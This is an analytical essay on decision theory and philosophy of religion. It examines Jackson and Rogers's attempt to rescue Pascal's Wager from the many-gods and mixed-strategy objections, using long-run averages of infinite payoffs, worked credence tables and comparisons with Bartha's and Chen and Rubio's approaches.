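# Jackson and Rogers's defence of Pascal's Wager against the many-gods and mixed-strategy objections

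## Pascal's argument and the two objections

Pascal's Wager is an argument for believing in God, or at least for taking steps towards belief, based on what a person stands to gain or lose. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, left it among his notes for an unfinished book, which are now known as the *Pensées*. Anselm and Aquinas had tried to prove that God exists. Pascal thought reason could not settle the matter, so he asked which way it is better to bet. The Muslim theologian Al-Ghazālī had made a similar argument centuries earlier. Pascal's version stands out because he reasoned explicitly about chances and stakes, and the philosopher Ian Hacking later called it "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory", the theory of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

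Many philosophers regard the argument as a hopeless failure, largely because of two objections. According to the many-gods objection, rival religions also promise infinite rewards, so the wager gives no way to choose among them. According to the mixed-strategy objection, leaving one's belief to the toss of a coin is as good a bet as believing outright. In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Jackson and Rogers (2019) accept that both objections identify a real fault in how the argument handles infinity, but deny that the fault undermines its substance. They conclude that possible infinite gains and losses deserve special weight in our decisions, and that finite ones matter only when the infinite ones balance. They do not claim that everyone should become a Christian, or a theist of any kind.

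### The wager as a calculation

A credence is a person's degree of confidence that a claim is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, illustrate this with a coin bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. For someone with a credence of 0.5 in each result, the bet has an expected value of (0.5 × $10) + (0.5 × −$1) = $4.50, while declining has an expected value of $0. According to standard decision theory, people should choose the option with the highest expected value, if there is one, so this person should take the bet.

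Pascal applied the same calculation to God. Wagering here means believing in a religion, or doing whatever else it requires for its reward. Pascal knew that people cannot believe at will, so he recommended a way of life that fosters belief. Alan Hájek's entry *Pascal's Wager* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the options in a table much like the one below, where p is a person's credence that God exists and each f is some finite number.

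| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ | ∞ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ | finite |

The top row has infinite expected value because multiplying ∞ by any positive number gives ∞, and so does adding any finite number to it. The expected value of wagering is therefore (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f₁) = ∞, whether p is 0.9 or one in a billion. How pleasant a godless life would be doesn't matter either, since f₃ is finite. Only a credence of exactly 0 blocks the argument. Jackson and Rogers use a table with −∞ in place of f₂, so that unbelievers risk an infinite loss as well as missing an infinite gain.

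### Many gods

In 1746 Denis Diderot dismissed the wager, writing, "An Imam could reason just as well this way". Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, turns the remark into a table with two gods, one who saves only Christians and one who saves only Muslims. Christianity and Islam then both have infinite expected value, so Pascal's argument fails to single out Christianity. Unbelief still has only finite expected value, because it earns no infinite reward under either god.

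Jackson and Rogers add hells, so that in their version each of the two religions sends everyone outside it to infinite punishment. They use "worldview" to mean a religion or a rival to religion.

| | Christianity is true | Islam is true | Atheism is true | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe Christianity | ∞ | −∞ | f | ∞ + −∞ |
| Believe Islam | −∞ | ∞ | f | ∞ + −∞ |
| Believe atheism | −∞ | −∞ | f | −∞ |

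The problem is the entry "∞ + −∞", which does not equal 0 or any other number. Suppose ∞ − ∞ were equal to some number x. Since ∞ + 1 is the same as ∞, replacing the first ∞ with ∞ + 1 should change nothing, yet it changes the answer to x + 1. No number equals itself plus one, so mathematicians leave the expression undefined. Even someone who is 99 per cent sure of Christianity and gives Islam one chance in a thousand multiplies both credences by infinity and gets the same undefined sum.

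Atheism still looks like the worst choice in this table, even without calculating expected values. If Christianity is true, the Christian does infinitely better than the atheist; if Islam is true, both face the same loss; if atheism is true, both get something finite. The same reasoning applies to the Muslim. This might suggest that the wager at least rules out unbelief, and that a sensible person should pick one of the religions and hope it is true.

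Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober supplied the case that removes this conclusion, in *Betting against Pascal's Wager* (1994). Perhaps some undiscovered laws of nature, with no god behind them, give atheists endless pleasure after death and theists endless pain. Jackson and Rogers call this hypothesis Atheism+. (It was a side point for Mougin and Sober, whose main argument against the wager is a different one.) Hardly anyone thinks it likely, but it involves no contradiction, and many philosophers hold that a rational person gives credence 0 only to contradictions. With Atheism+ in the third column, the table becomes symmetrical:

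| | Christianity is true | Islam is true | Atheism+ is true | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe Christianity | ∞ | −∞ | −∞ | ∞ + −∞ + −∞ |
| Believe Islam | −∞ | ∞ | −∞ | ∞ + −∞ + −∞ |
| Believe atheism | −∞ | −∞ | ∞ | ∞ + −∞ + −∞ |

Each option now has one heaven and two hells, so each expected value is undefined. Pascal cannot easily dismiss Atheism+ as far-fetched, because his own argument depended on small credences counting for as much as large ones.

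A rival hypothesis must meet two conditions to do this sort of damage. First, it must offer something infinite, or wagering on Pascal's God will have the higher expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* exclude Kali and Odin on this ground. Second, it must exclude followers of the other worldviews from what it offers. A god who saved everybody would also give unbelief an infinite expected value, but Duncan points out that the theist would still have the safer bet, winning under that god and also under the god of his or her own religion. Atheism+ meets both conditions, as does Duncan's preferred example, a god who saves only sceptics.

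### Mixed strategies

The other objection needs no rival to Pascal's God. Antony Duff raised it in a short paper of 1986, and Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, developed it at length. A mixed strategy lets chance decide whether one wagers. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and will wager for God on heads and against God on tails. Wagering for God has infinite expected value and wagering against has a finite one, so the toss is worth

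(½ × ∞) + (½ × a finite number) = ∞.

Deciding to wager for God only if a coin lands heads has the same infinite expected utility as wagering outright. So does deciding to wager only if a die lands on six, or only if one wins a lottery with a million tickets. Hájek's most extreme example is a person who will wager only if they see a meteor pass through a mountainside by quantum tunnelling.

The calculation assumes that tails leads to a finite outcome. Jackson and Rogers assign −∞ to unbelief, so the toss combines a chance of heaven with a chance of hell and its expected value is undefined, although they too describe it as infinite. This does little to help Pascal's argument, because someone who wagers outright might still lapse into unbelief, and under the same assignment that small chance of hell makes the expected value of outright wagering undefined as well.

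Duff and Hájek extend the objection from people who set up odd gambles to everyone. In the encyclopedia's example, a person who ignores the whole question and goes out for a hamburger might still come to believe in God one day. The chance may be tiny, but it is not zero, and any nonzero chance multiplied by ∞ is ∞. Going out for a hamburger therefore has the same expected value as a lifetime of devotion. So does a determined effort to avoid belief, since the effort might fail. Duff concluded that he had no reason to try to make his own belief more probable, because a higher probability could not raise an expected value that was already infinite.

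The many-gods objection disputes the premise that Pascal's table contains all the possibilities that matter, and concludes that the wager cannot settle which religion to choose. The mixed-strategy objection grants Pascal his single God, his payoffs, a positive credence and the rule of maximizing expected value, but Hájek claims that the conclusion still does not follow, so the argument is invalid. Hájek considered the reply that the coin toss is just a row missing from the table, which would make this a dispute about a premise too. He answered that decision theorists normally list only the pure options and assume that the mixtures are available as well, and that no table could list every mixture because there are uncountably many. He added that the label "invalid" may not matter much in the end.

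The mixed-strategy objection also does far more damage if it succeeds. Every action then has the same expected value, so practical reasoning of any kind becomes useless. Hájek took this as a refutation of using infinite payoffs in this way. Sceptics face the same problem, which the encyclopedia calls "Pascal's Revenge". Anyone who gives even a small credence to Pascal's description of the situation must multiply that credence by infinity, so all their choices tie as well.

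### Two earlier replies

Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, defended the original argument by considering what happens if the coin lands tails. The gambler is still an unbeliever facing the same wager, so if tossing the coin was rational before, it is rational again. The probability of ten tails in a row is about one in a thousand, and if the tosses continue without limit, heads will eventually come up with probability 1. Monton argued that since the gambler can foresee ending up a believer, it makes sense to skip the tossing and wager now.

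Hájek had anticipated something like this in a note, holding that a gambler who gets tails still has infinite expected value whatever he or she does next. Monton answered with the example of a raffle ticket that has a 10 per cent chance of winning $500. It is worth $50 before the draw and nothing after it loses. He is right about the ticket, and right that a lost toss is worth nothing more, but Hájek's note was about the gambler's next action, which could be something as ordinary as eating lunch. Monton conceded most of this in his closing caveats. He allowed that for people who might come to believe without trying, ordinary unbelieving life arguably has infinite expected value already, and that his argument gives them no incentive to try. His argument also does not affect the strategy of putting off belief for fifty years, which has infinite expected value as long as there is some chance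 of living that long.

Steven Robertson's 2012 reply challenged the mathematics. A series of gambles need not lead to belief with probability 1, because the gambler can make each one less favourable than the last. Robertson's gambler rolls a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one, and so on through the squares, and wagers for God only if a particular side comes up. The probability of still being an unbeliever is 3/4 after one roll, 2/3 after two and 5/8 after three, and it approaches 1/2 as the rolls continue. Each roll has infinite expected value on Pascal's terms, but even an endless sequence of them leaves an even chance of never wagering for God.

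Kenny Easwaran and Monton replied in the same year that the sequence need not take forever. If time is continuous, the gambler could in principle fit all of Robertson's rolls into a moment, and would then face the wager again. They proved that a person who gambles at uncountably many times, with some non-zero chance of wagering at each, will wager at one of them with probability 1. Robertson's strategy fails there because it needs the chances to keep shrinking, and among uncountably many positive chances, infinitely many must exceed some fixed size. Easwaran and Monton admitted that nobody could physically roll dice this way, but held that a real person should act as an idealized version of that person would eventually act. This is a demanding standard for someone who meant to toss one coin, and it does not resolve the hamburger example.

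George Schlesinger had proposed a simpler remedy in 1994. When several options have infinite expected value, he argued, a person should choose the one most likely to deliver the infinite prize. Wagering outright then beats the coin toss, which presumably beats having lunch. Askell's *Common objections to Pascal’s wager* (2012) applies the same reasoning to rolling dice and drinking beer. The rule also helps with many gods, since a person can back the most probable one. Duncan, a critic of the wager, finds the rule plausible and supports it with a good example. An urn holds a million marbles, all black except for one white one. One ticket wins infinite happiness if a black marble is drawn, and another wins it only if the white one is. Standard expected value ranks the tickets equally, but anyone would choose the first.

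Hájek agreed that the rule is plausible at first sight but noted that Pascal never appeals to it, so Pascal's own argument remains invalid. That matters mostly to readers of Pascal. Roy Sorensen made the stronger objection that the rule is ad hoc, introduced to handle awkward cases without the theoretical support that maximizing expected value has. Paul Bartha later tried to supply that support with a theory of ratios between payoffs. Hájek and Jackson also ask what a person is supposed to maximize. If the choice is no longer just between wagering and not wagering, the best option might be trying to believe, or intending to, and it is unclear which of these makes belief most probable.

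Schlesinger's rule is also too narrow for the problem, because he framed it for infinite expected values and those in the Atheism+ table are undefined. A person guided only by the chance of heaven would ignore the chance of hell. The rule also treats all heavens alike, so a follower of Schlesinger must choose a 30 per cent chance of endless mild contentment over a 29 per cent chance of endless ecstasy. Jackson and Rogers want a ranking that depends on both the quality of an afterlife and its probability.

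## How Jackson and Rogers rank infinite payoffs

Jackson and Rogers start from two choices that seem easy. In the first, a person may pick either of two heavens. One endlessly repeats a mildly happy moment, such as eating a decent meal, and the other endlessly repeats a moment of great joy, such as a wedding day. The joyful heaven is plainly better, but standard expected value ranks them equally because both add up to infinity. In the second choice, the heavens are equally pleasant, but one has a probability of 0.999999 and the other has a probability of 0.000001, with annihilation as the alternative in both cases. The more probable heaven is obviously the better choice, but the expected values are again equal.

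The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey had made the second point in 1983, using chances of 0.99 and 0.01, and held that Pascal's Wager lies outside the scope of standard decision theory. Jackson and Rogers conclude instead that the arithmetic needs to be fixed. They argue that if it can be rational to prefer one infinite good to another, a calculation that gives both the same value leaves something out. They call the objections that rely on such calculations "structural, but not substantive".

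In both examples, one heaven is better in one respect and no worse in the other, so they are easy to rank. A usable method must also weigh a better heaven against a more probable one and subtract hells. Jackson and Rogers offer such a method, but only as an example of how the repair might be made.

### The method

Jackson and Rogers assume that a person could exist forever but could not experience infinite pleasure at any moment, just as someone might conceivably eat forever but could not eat an infinite amount at one sitting. Every afterlife then has a finite value per year, and its total value can be infinite only if it lasts forever. They multiply the yearly value by a number of years, rather than by infinity, and see how the totals change as that number grows.

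They work in tables, but the procedure amounts to a short formula. The expected value of an option after T years is

V(T) = Σ p × u × min(T, L),

where Σ means adding up over all the worldviews. For each worldview, p is the person's credence in it, u is what the option yields per year if that worldview is true (a negative number for a punishment), and L is the length of its afterlife. The term min(T, L) is the smaller of T and L, so a 100-year afterlife stops counting after 100 years.

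Jackson and Rogers compare options by their ratio in the limit, the ratio their total values approach as T grows. If mild happiness is worth 1 unit a day and ecstasy 100, the ratio is 1:100 after any number of days, and so also in the limit. Dividing V(T) by T and letting T grow is often simpler, and gives an option's long-run value per year. Finite afterlives add nothing to this figure, because a fixed total divided by ever more years approaches zero.

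Hájek had described this kind of average in 2003, as one of four ways to make Pascal's argument valid. He imagined endless supplies of coffee, cognac and schnapps, worth 1, 2 and 2.1 units per unit of time. All three have infinite total value, but their averages rank them correctly and show that cognac and schnapps are close in value. Jackson and Rogers extend the idea to many worldviews at once, with punishments as well as rewards.

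Some heavens have no steady yearly value. If the pleasures and pains repeat in a cycle, Jackson and Rogers use the average over the cycle. If they never repeat but always stay above or below some level, a ranking may still be possible. Jackson and Rogers leave out heavens with no pattern at all because, they argue, nobody has a clear idea of how to rank them.

The assumption about single moments has to set a fixed ceiling on human enjoyment, not just require that it be finite. In a note, Jackson and Rogers warn that if there were no limit to what a person could enjoy in a finite time, a "super-worldview" could promise so much pleasure that it would win even at a tiny credence. Requiring only finite enjoyment would not rule out such promises, since even a trillion trillion units a year is finite.

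### Peter's eight worldviews

Jackson and Rogers illustrate the method with a fictional man named Peter, who is choosing among eight simplified worldviews. Under each, followers gain 10 units a year. Outsiders lose 10 units a year under most of them, 20 under Islam and Christianity, and none under universalism, the view that everyone goes to heaven. "Plato" stands for a worldview very loosely based on the *Republic*, with a 10,000-year afterlife.

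If Peter believes atheism, his expected value for each of the first 100 years is

5 + 2 − 1 − 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 3.6.

The 5 is his 0.5 credence in atheism times 10 units. The 2 comes from universalism, which saves him whatever he believes. The negative numbers come from the six worldviews that would punish him. After 100 years the 5 stops and the other amounts continue. The table gives his totals at three dates and his long-run value per year.

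| Peter believes | Credence | Length of afterlife | 100 years | 10,000 years | 100 trillion years | Long-run value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 0.5 | 100 years | 360 | −13,500 | −40 trillion | 0.6 |
| Universalism | 0.2 | endless | −640 | −14,500 | −40 trillion | 0.6 |
| Plato | 0.1 | 10,000 years | −440 | 5,500 | −40 trillion | 0.6 |
| Buddhism | 0.1 | 100 trillion years | −440 | 5,500 | 160 trillion | 0.6 |
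| Mormonism | 0.03 | endless | −580 | −8,500 | 20 trillion | 1.2 |
| Hinduism | 0.03 | endless | −580 | −8,500 | 20 trillion | 1.2 |
| Islam | 0.03 | endless | −550 | −5,500 | 50 trillion | 1.5 |
| Christianity | 0.01 | endless | −610 | −11,500 | −10 trillion | 0.9 |

Atheism leads after 100 years because Peter thinks it the most probable. Buddhism leads after 100 trillion years because it is the most probable of the worldviews whose rewards are still continuing and go only to their own followers. Universalism is more probable, but its heaven is open to everyone and so favours no option. In the limit, only the endless afterlives count. The ratios, in the order of the table, are 2:2:2:2:4:4:5:3, and Jackson and Rogers conclude that Peter should choose Islam. He gives Islam, Mormonism and Hinduism the same credence, so Islam's lead over the other two comes entirely from its larger penalty.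 Jackson and Rogers jump from 100 trillion years to numbers with a hundred zeros and more, but on their figures Islam overtakes Buddhism after about 222 trillion years.

The 10,000-year column differs from the published one, which contains two slips. Jackson and Rogers give atheism the lowest value, −239,500, but the entries in that row add up to −139,500, which makes universalism lowest at −140,500. Their entries are also ten times too large for 10,000 years, since 2 units a year would come to 20,000 and they print 200,000. Correcting this too gives −13,500 for atheism and −14,500 for universalism, which is still lowest. Neither slip affects the limit.

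Four options tie at 0.6 because none of them leads to an endless reward that the others don't. Jackson and Rogers say that finite payoffs should break such ties, which would rank Buddhism first of the four, followed by Plato, atheism, and universalism.

### Coin tosses

Long-run value per year separates outright wagering from the coin toss that the mixed-strategy objection had put level with it. Suppose Peter will believe Islam on heads and atheism on tails. The toss is worth

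(0.5 × 1.5) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 1.05,

which is less than the 1.5 he gets by choosing Islam directly. An average of two values can never exceed the larger one, so no coin, die or lottery can beat the best option.

Jackson and Rogers instead explain the result by saying that a coin toss halves the value of the option it might lead to, and so always lowers it. This ignores the outcome on tails and fails when values are negative. If Peter moved all his credence in universalism to atheism, every option would lose 2 units a year, leaving Islam at −0.5 and atheism at −1.4. Halving −0.5 gives −0.25, which would make the coin toss look better than choosing Islam. The toss is worth −0.95, the average of the two values, so it is worse than choosing Islam.

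The same calculation applies to someone who goes out for a hamburger and might still end up a believer. If q is the probability that Peter ends up believing in Islam, and he otherwise remains an atheist, his long-run value per year is 0.6 + 0.9q. A hamburger that leaves him with a 1 per cent chance is worth 0.609. On this measure, unlike Duff's, every increase in q is an improvement. The measure also applies to sincere attempts at conversion. Jackson and Rogers accept that such attempts must be assigned a probability of success, and the calculation must also include what happens if they fail.

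### Ratios and the zero point

Jackson and Rogers give only one example, and small changes to it show that ratios are a poor way to state their results. Suppose Peter's credence in universalism falls from 0.2 to 0.14 and his credence in atheism rises from 0.5 to 0.56. Jackson and Rogers did not consider these inputs, but under their formula every option loses 0.6 a year. Islam is now worth 0.9 a year, Mormonism and Hinduism 0.6, Christianity 0.3, and the other four, including atheism, 0. The ratio of Islam to atheism is therefore undefined, but the order has not changed, and Islam is still 0.9 a year better than atheism.

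If universalism's credence falls to 0 in the same way, the values become −0.5 for Islam and −1.4 for atheism. Their ratio is 5:14, and a reader who took the larger number in the ratio for the better option would choose atheism. A universalist heaven adds the same amount to every option, which changes all the ratios but gives Peter no reason to prefer one option to another. Ranking the options by long-run value per year avoids this problem and keeps everything in the method that matters for Peter's choice.

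Paul Bartha's ratios avoid it too. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, measures from a base point, an outcome no better than any of those he is comparing. For finite utilities, the utility of A relative to B with base point Z is

(U(A) − U(Z)) / (U(B) − U(Z)).

Adding the same amount to all three utilities doesn't change the answer. With atheism as the base point, the utility of Islam relative to Mormonism is (1.5 − 0.6) / (1.2 − 0.6) = 1.5 in Peter's original case, and still 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 after universalism falls to 0.14.

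Bartha designed his ratios for infinite goods, which he defines through preferences between gambles. With a poor earthly life as the base point, heaven is infinitely better than a pleasant earthly life if a person would give up the pleasant life for any chance of heaven, however small, and accept the poor life if the gamble failed. He then scores every outcome relative to the best one. In Pascal's original table, salvation scores 1 and everything else scores 0. *Infinity in Pascal’s Wager* calculates that, for someone whose credence in God is p, wagering outright is worth p and the mixed strategy of tossing a fair coin to decide whether to wager is worth p/2.

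This gives theoretical support to Schlesinger's rule of choosing the most probable infinite prize, which had lacked it. Bartha proves that his relative utilities obey the usual expected-value calculation, and he gives up only one of the standard axioms about preference, continuity. It requires that for any outcome ranked between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good. Nobody who values heaven as Pascal did can accept continuity, since no gamble between heaven and nothing would be exactly as good as a dollar.

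Bartha's approach is less useful for comparing one heaven with another. He suggests, as an optional principle, that someone on earth should treat any two infinitely good prizes as equal when gambling for them. His followers, like Schlesinger's, will therefore take the 30 per cent chance of mild contentment over the 29 per cent chance of ecstasy. Jackson and Rogers value contentment at 1 unit a day and ecstasy at 100, so the chance of contentment is worth 0.3 a day and the chance of ecstasy 29. Their method does better here, but it depends on someone supplying those numbers. *Infinity in Pascal’s Wager* objects to all versions of the wager that replace ∞ with more manageable quantities, because the result varies with the exact values and nothing privileges one set over another. Jackson and Rogers accept the dependence on credences and regard it as an improvement on Pascal.

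### Discounting the future

The method counts a year of happiness equally whenever it comes. Economists often assume that people care less about later years, and even a modest discount changes Peter's result. Suppose he gives each year 1 per cent less weight than the year before. The weights 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on add up to 100, so an endless heaven counts for no more than 100 undiscounted years would. The 100 years of atheism count for about 63.4. Believing atheism is then worth

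(5 × 63.4) − (1.4 × 100) = 177,

while Plato and Buddhism come next at −257 each, and Islam stands at −367. These figures are not in Jackson and Rogers either, and they owe something to an odd feature of Peter's table, which makes religious believers miserable for a century if atheism is true. With neutral lives for the believers, atheism would still lead, by 177 to 60. It would fall behind once the believers' lives were worth more than about 3.7 units a year, against the atheists' 10.

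Jackson and Rogers respond by doubting that discounting is rational at all. Most people think it foolish for a smoker to ignore his later health or for a worker to save nothing for retirement. They add that discounting threatens the wager only if it has a sharp cut-off, a date beyond which the person does not care at all. Someone who cared only about the next 500 years should accept a dollar to be tortured for the 500 years after that, which is absurd.

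The example works against cut-offs, but the claim that only cut-offs matter is wrong. With a discount of 1 per cent a year, the value of each year in heaven never falls to zero, yet the total value of an endless heaven is finite. Hájek noted this in 2003, so he set the discount rate in his own version to zero. Jackson and Rogers are right about weights that shrink slowly enough, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whose sum grows without limit. With a constant percentage discount, though, Islam comes first for Peter only if the rate is below about six parts in a thousand trillion a year.

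They therefore need their more general point, that it is irrational to care less about something simply because it is further in the future. This point has some force even against a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, which makes a year of agony 2,000 years from now matter less than a tenth of a second of agony today.

Other people discount the future because they are unsure they will be there to enjoy it. Jackson and Rogers answer that the chance of dying makes the afterlife more pressing, and that people who doubt they would survive death can include that doubt in the decision table as another probability. A constant yearly risk of ceasing to exist would be a harder problem, because it works exactly like a discount. But anyone who gives some credence to an afterlife without that risk still has an infinite payoff to consider.

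### Whether this is still Pascal's salvation

Hájek rejects long-run averages for a different reason, even though they make the argument valid. Pascal wrote that "unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it", and Hájek takes him to have believed that nothing could be better than salvation. But if heavens are ranked by their long-run averages, one worth 11 units a year is better than one worth 10.

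Hájek put this as a dilemma for every version of the wager. If the value of salvation is ∞, adding to it makes no difference, but neither does halving its probability, so letting a coin toss decide whether to wager is as good as wagering outright. If halving the value reduces it, then adding to it increases it, and God could have offered more. He considered whether a ceiling on human enjoyment would help, since no one could then appreciate a greater reward, but replied that God could have created people with a higher ceiling.

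Bartha claims to escape the dilemma by never giving salvation a value of its own. He says only that salvation is infinitely better than any earthly outcome and that no outcome is better than salvation, and he can still distinguish a coin toss from outright wagering. Jackson and Rogers accept that Pascal might have rejected their version, but they regard this as a problem for Pascal's theology. They want to know whether possible infinite gains and losses give people a reason to act, which does not depend on whether a still better heaven is conceivable.

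Hájek and Jackson later described the choice as one between the claim that a 0.9 chance of an infinite reward is better than a 0.1 chance and the claim that salvation is the best thing possible. The first claim is much harder to deny. Michael Rota has suggested keeping part of the second by saying that salvation is the best thing possible for human beings as they are. Jackson and Rogers use the idea that salvation can be improved on to argue that people would have a reason to aim for a higher level of heaven even if everyone goes there, since some levels might be worth ten units of happiness a day and others twelve.

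## Whether differing credences settle the choice among religions

Jackson and Rogers answer the many-gods objection by using a person's credences to choose among religions. In *Faithfully Taking Pascal's Wager* (2023), Jackson still regards the relevance of probability as the most plausible reply to both that objection and the mixed-strategy objection. The resulting rule, which Jackson states in *Pragmatic Arguments for Theism*, is that, all else equal, a person should wager on the religion in which they have the highest credence.

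Peter's table shows how much the condition matters. Suppose a religion has an endless afterlife in which followers gain r units a year and outsiders lose d. If Peter has credence p in it, following it replaces an expected yearly loss of p × d with an expected yearly gain of p × r, which is an advantage over atheism of p × (r + d) a year.

| Religion | Credence | Reward | Penalty | Yearly advantage over atheism |
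|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam | 0.03 | 10 | 20 | 0.9 |
| Mormonism | 0.03 | 10 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Hinduism | 0.03 | 10 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Christianity | 0.01 | 10 | 20 | 0.3 |

Jackson and Rogers give neither this formula nor the variations on Peter's case below, but the formula reproduces the differences between their final results. If reward plus penalty is the same for every religion, the most probable religion is the best bet. The rule covers only religions that reserve an endless reward for their followers, so it doesn't apply to universalism.

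### Unequal heavens and hells

In Peter's table, Islam's harsher hell only breaks a tie, but it could also outweigh a difference in credence. If Peter's credence in Islam fell to 0.025, its advantage would be 0.025 × 30 = 0.75, and he should still choose it over Mormonism and Hinduism, which he would consider more probable. Islam would lead as long as his credence in it stayed above 0.02.

A worse hell can make up for a much lower credence. Suppose Peter hears of a god who gives followers the usual 10 units a year and makes everyone else lose 10,000. If Peter's credence in this god is only 0.0001, following him has an advantage of 0.0001 × 10,010 = 1.001 a year. That beats Islam's 0.9, although Peter thinks Islam is 300 times as probable. In one way, expected value should work like this, since people sensibly insure their houses against fires they don't expect. But insurers can check what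 a house is worth, whereas a preacher can easily describe a worse hell.

In *Pascal's Wager for Christianity*, Jackson offers two ways to argue for a specifically Christian wager. One is to argue that Christianity is more probable than its rivals, even if it is improbable in absolute terms. She suspects that many Western atheists already think this. The other is to argue that there is more to gain or lose if Christianity is true, which might persuade followers of other religions without any new evidence. For Peter, the second argument would require a Christian penalty of more than 80 units a year, four times the one in his table, and Muslims could respond by raising the penalty they claim.

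Jackson and Rogers warn of a "super-worldview", the extreme case of this competition, which promises enough to win even at a tiny credence. Its heaven could start small and keep improving, with 1 unit in the first year, 2 in the second, and so on. Each moment is only finitely good, but the average over T years is (T + 1)/2, which grows without limit. This heaven would beat every steady heaven at any positive credence.

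The method needs a fixed limit, M, on how much anyone can gain or lose in a year. A religion with credence p then has an advantage of at most 2 × M × p. If M is 20, a religion needs a credence above 0.0225 to beat Islam's advantage of 0.9, but if M is 10,000, any credence above 0.000045 could be enough. Jackson and Rogers's comparison with eating suggests such a limit, because a stomach can hold only so much. But religions often promise new bodies and minds. To keep the limit, Peter would need a credence of 0 that a god could enlarge human capacities, and such a god seems at least as possible as Atheism+.

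### Surreal numbers

Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, rank infinite payoffs using John Conway's surreal numbers rather than by averaging the payoffs over time. Infinite surreal numbers obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. If ω is an infinite surreal number, then ω/2 is smaller than ω, ω + 1 is larger, and ω − ω is 0. A coin toss between wagering and not wagering is therefore worth less than wagering outright. Chen and Rubio also prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy adapted versions of the standard axioms chooses as if maximizing a surreal expected value.

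They apply the theory to three gods. Zeus gives his followers ω and everyone else −ω. Athena gives everyone ω. Apollo gives atheists ω and everyone else −ω. If there is no god, life is worth 100 whatever a person believes. Someone with credences of 0.5 in Zeus, 0.3 in Athena, 0.1 in Apollo and 0.1 in no god gets these values:

Following Zeus: 0.5ω + 0.3ω − 0.1ω + 10 = 0.7ω + 10

Atheism: −0.5ω + 0.3ω + 0.1ω + 10 = −0.1ω + 10

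Zeus is the better choice, but with credences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, atheism has the higher expected utility, 0.3ω + 50 against 0.1ω + 50. Chen and Rubio conclude that the wager is mathematically coherent but does not provide what its supporters promise, a reason to be religious whatever the evidence. Jackson and Rogers had already given up that aim, so their disagreement with Chen and Rubio is less about the mathematics than about whether the result counts as rescuing the wager.

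The surreal numbers also include infinities of different sizes. Chen and Rubio give an example in which Apollo's heaven is larger than any finite multiple of what Zeus offers. Atheism is then the best choice even though the credence in Zeus is 0.5 and the credence in Apollo is 0.1, and it would remain so if the credence in Apollo were one in a billion. Only an infinitesimal credence in Apollo, smaller than every ordinary positive number, could make Zeus the best choice. A fixed yearly limit would exclude this super-worldview from Jackson and Rogers's method, because no endless heaven could then be infinitely better than another steady one.

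### When unbelief is the better bet

Peter can also use the formula for religions to decide when to remain an atheist. Suppose he transfers some of his credence in ordinary atheism to Atheism+, with a reward of 10 units a year for atheists and a penalty of 10 for theists. Atheism then gains 20 times that credence relative to Islam, so it is worth more than Islam when that credence exceeds 0.9/20 = 0.045. At 0.05, atheism is worth 1.1 a year and Islam 1.0.

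Jackson and Rogers agree that people with a high enough credence in Atheism+ should remain atheists, but they expect that most people will find some religion more probable, which would make that religion the better bet. They offer no evidence about most people's credences, but 4.5 per cent does seem high for a hypothesis that philosophers devised to make a point.

In her chapter on Christianity, Jackson argues for the stronger conclusion that atheism and agnosticism are irrational if at least one traditional religion is more likely than Atheism+, a world in which atheists go to heaven and theists to hell. This holds when the payoffs are equal and Atheism+ is the only hypothesis that favours atheists, but there could be several. Suppose Peter gives a credence of 0.02 to each of three such hypotheses, with rewards and penalties of 10. Each is less probable than Islam, but together they give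 atheism an advantage of 0.06 × 20 = 1.2, which is more than Islam's 0.9.

The "Homer Simpson objection" starts from Homer's worry that if his family has picked the wrong god, going to church only makes the real one angrier. Jackson and Rogers, who credit Ofra Magidor with the objection, develop this into a theology in which a jealous god wants people to join the right religion, but would rather they had no religion than a wrong one. This god need not reward atheists, and might instead annihilate them while sending followers of rival religions to an especially painful hell.

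On Peter's figures, an ordinary hell is enough to make atheism his best option. Suppose all four religions in the table above have jealous gods, who give their own followers 10 units a year, atheists nothing, and followers of rival religions −10. As a Muslim, Peter has an expected gain of 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 a year from Islam, but an expected loss of 0.07 × 10 = 0.7 from the other three. He does 0.4 a year better as an atheist, and the other religions are no better for him than Islam. With equal rewards and penalties, a religion beats atheism only if a person's credence in it exceeds their combined credence in its jealous rivals, so being the most probable religion is no longer enough.

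Jackson and Rogers concede that people who accept Homer's theology may have good reason not to practise a religion, but they doubt that many readers will accept it. Religions make many of the same demands, such as prayer and helping the poor, so followers of the wrong one still do much of what the true god wants. Jackson and Rogers compare God to a parent who invites two children to an anniversary party. One brings a slightly wrong present, while the other ignores the invitation and says the parent doesn't exist.

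The comparison works best if the two religions worship the same God, as Christians and Muslims arguably do, and is less convincing if one regards the other's god as an idol. Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, cites the commandment "Thou shalt have no other gods before me" as an example of the exclusive demands that create the problem.

Jackson and Rogers also point out that the objection disappears if there is no hell and everyone outside the true religion is annihilated. Any of Peter's four religions would then beat atheism, but Islam would lose its lead and tie with Mormonism and Hinduism at 0.3 a year. Finally, they reply that they never claimed the calculation must favour religion. An atheist could agree that infinite payoffs deserve attention, do the calculation and remain an atheist.

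### Which gods belong in the table

These calculations all start from a list of hypotheses, and it is unclear where the list should end. In 1966 James Cargile showed how easily it can grow, since for each real number there might be a god who wants people to contemplate that number above all else. Jackson and Rogers reply that any decision involves infinitely many ways the world could be, so every decision table leaves some out. They see no reason to treat the choice of a religion differently.

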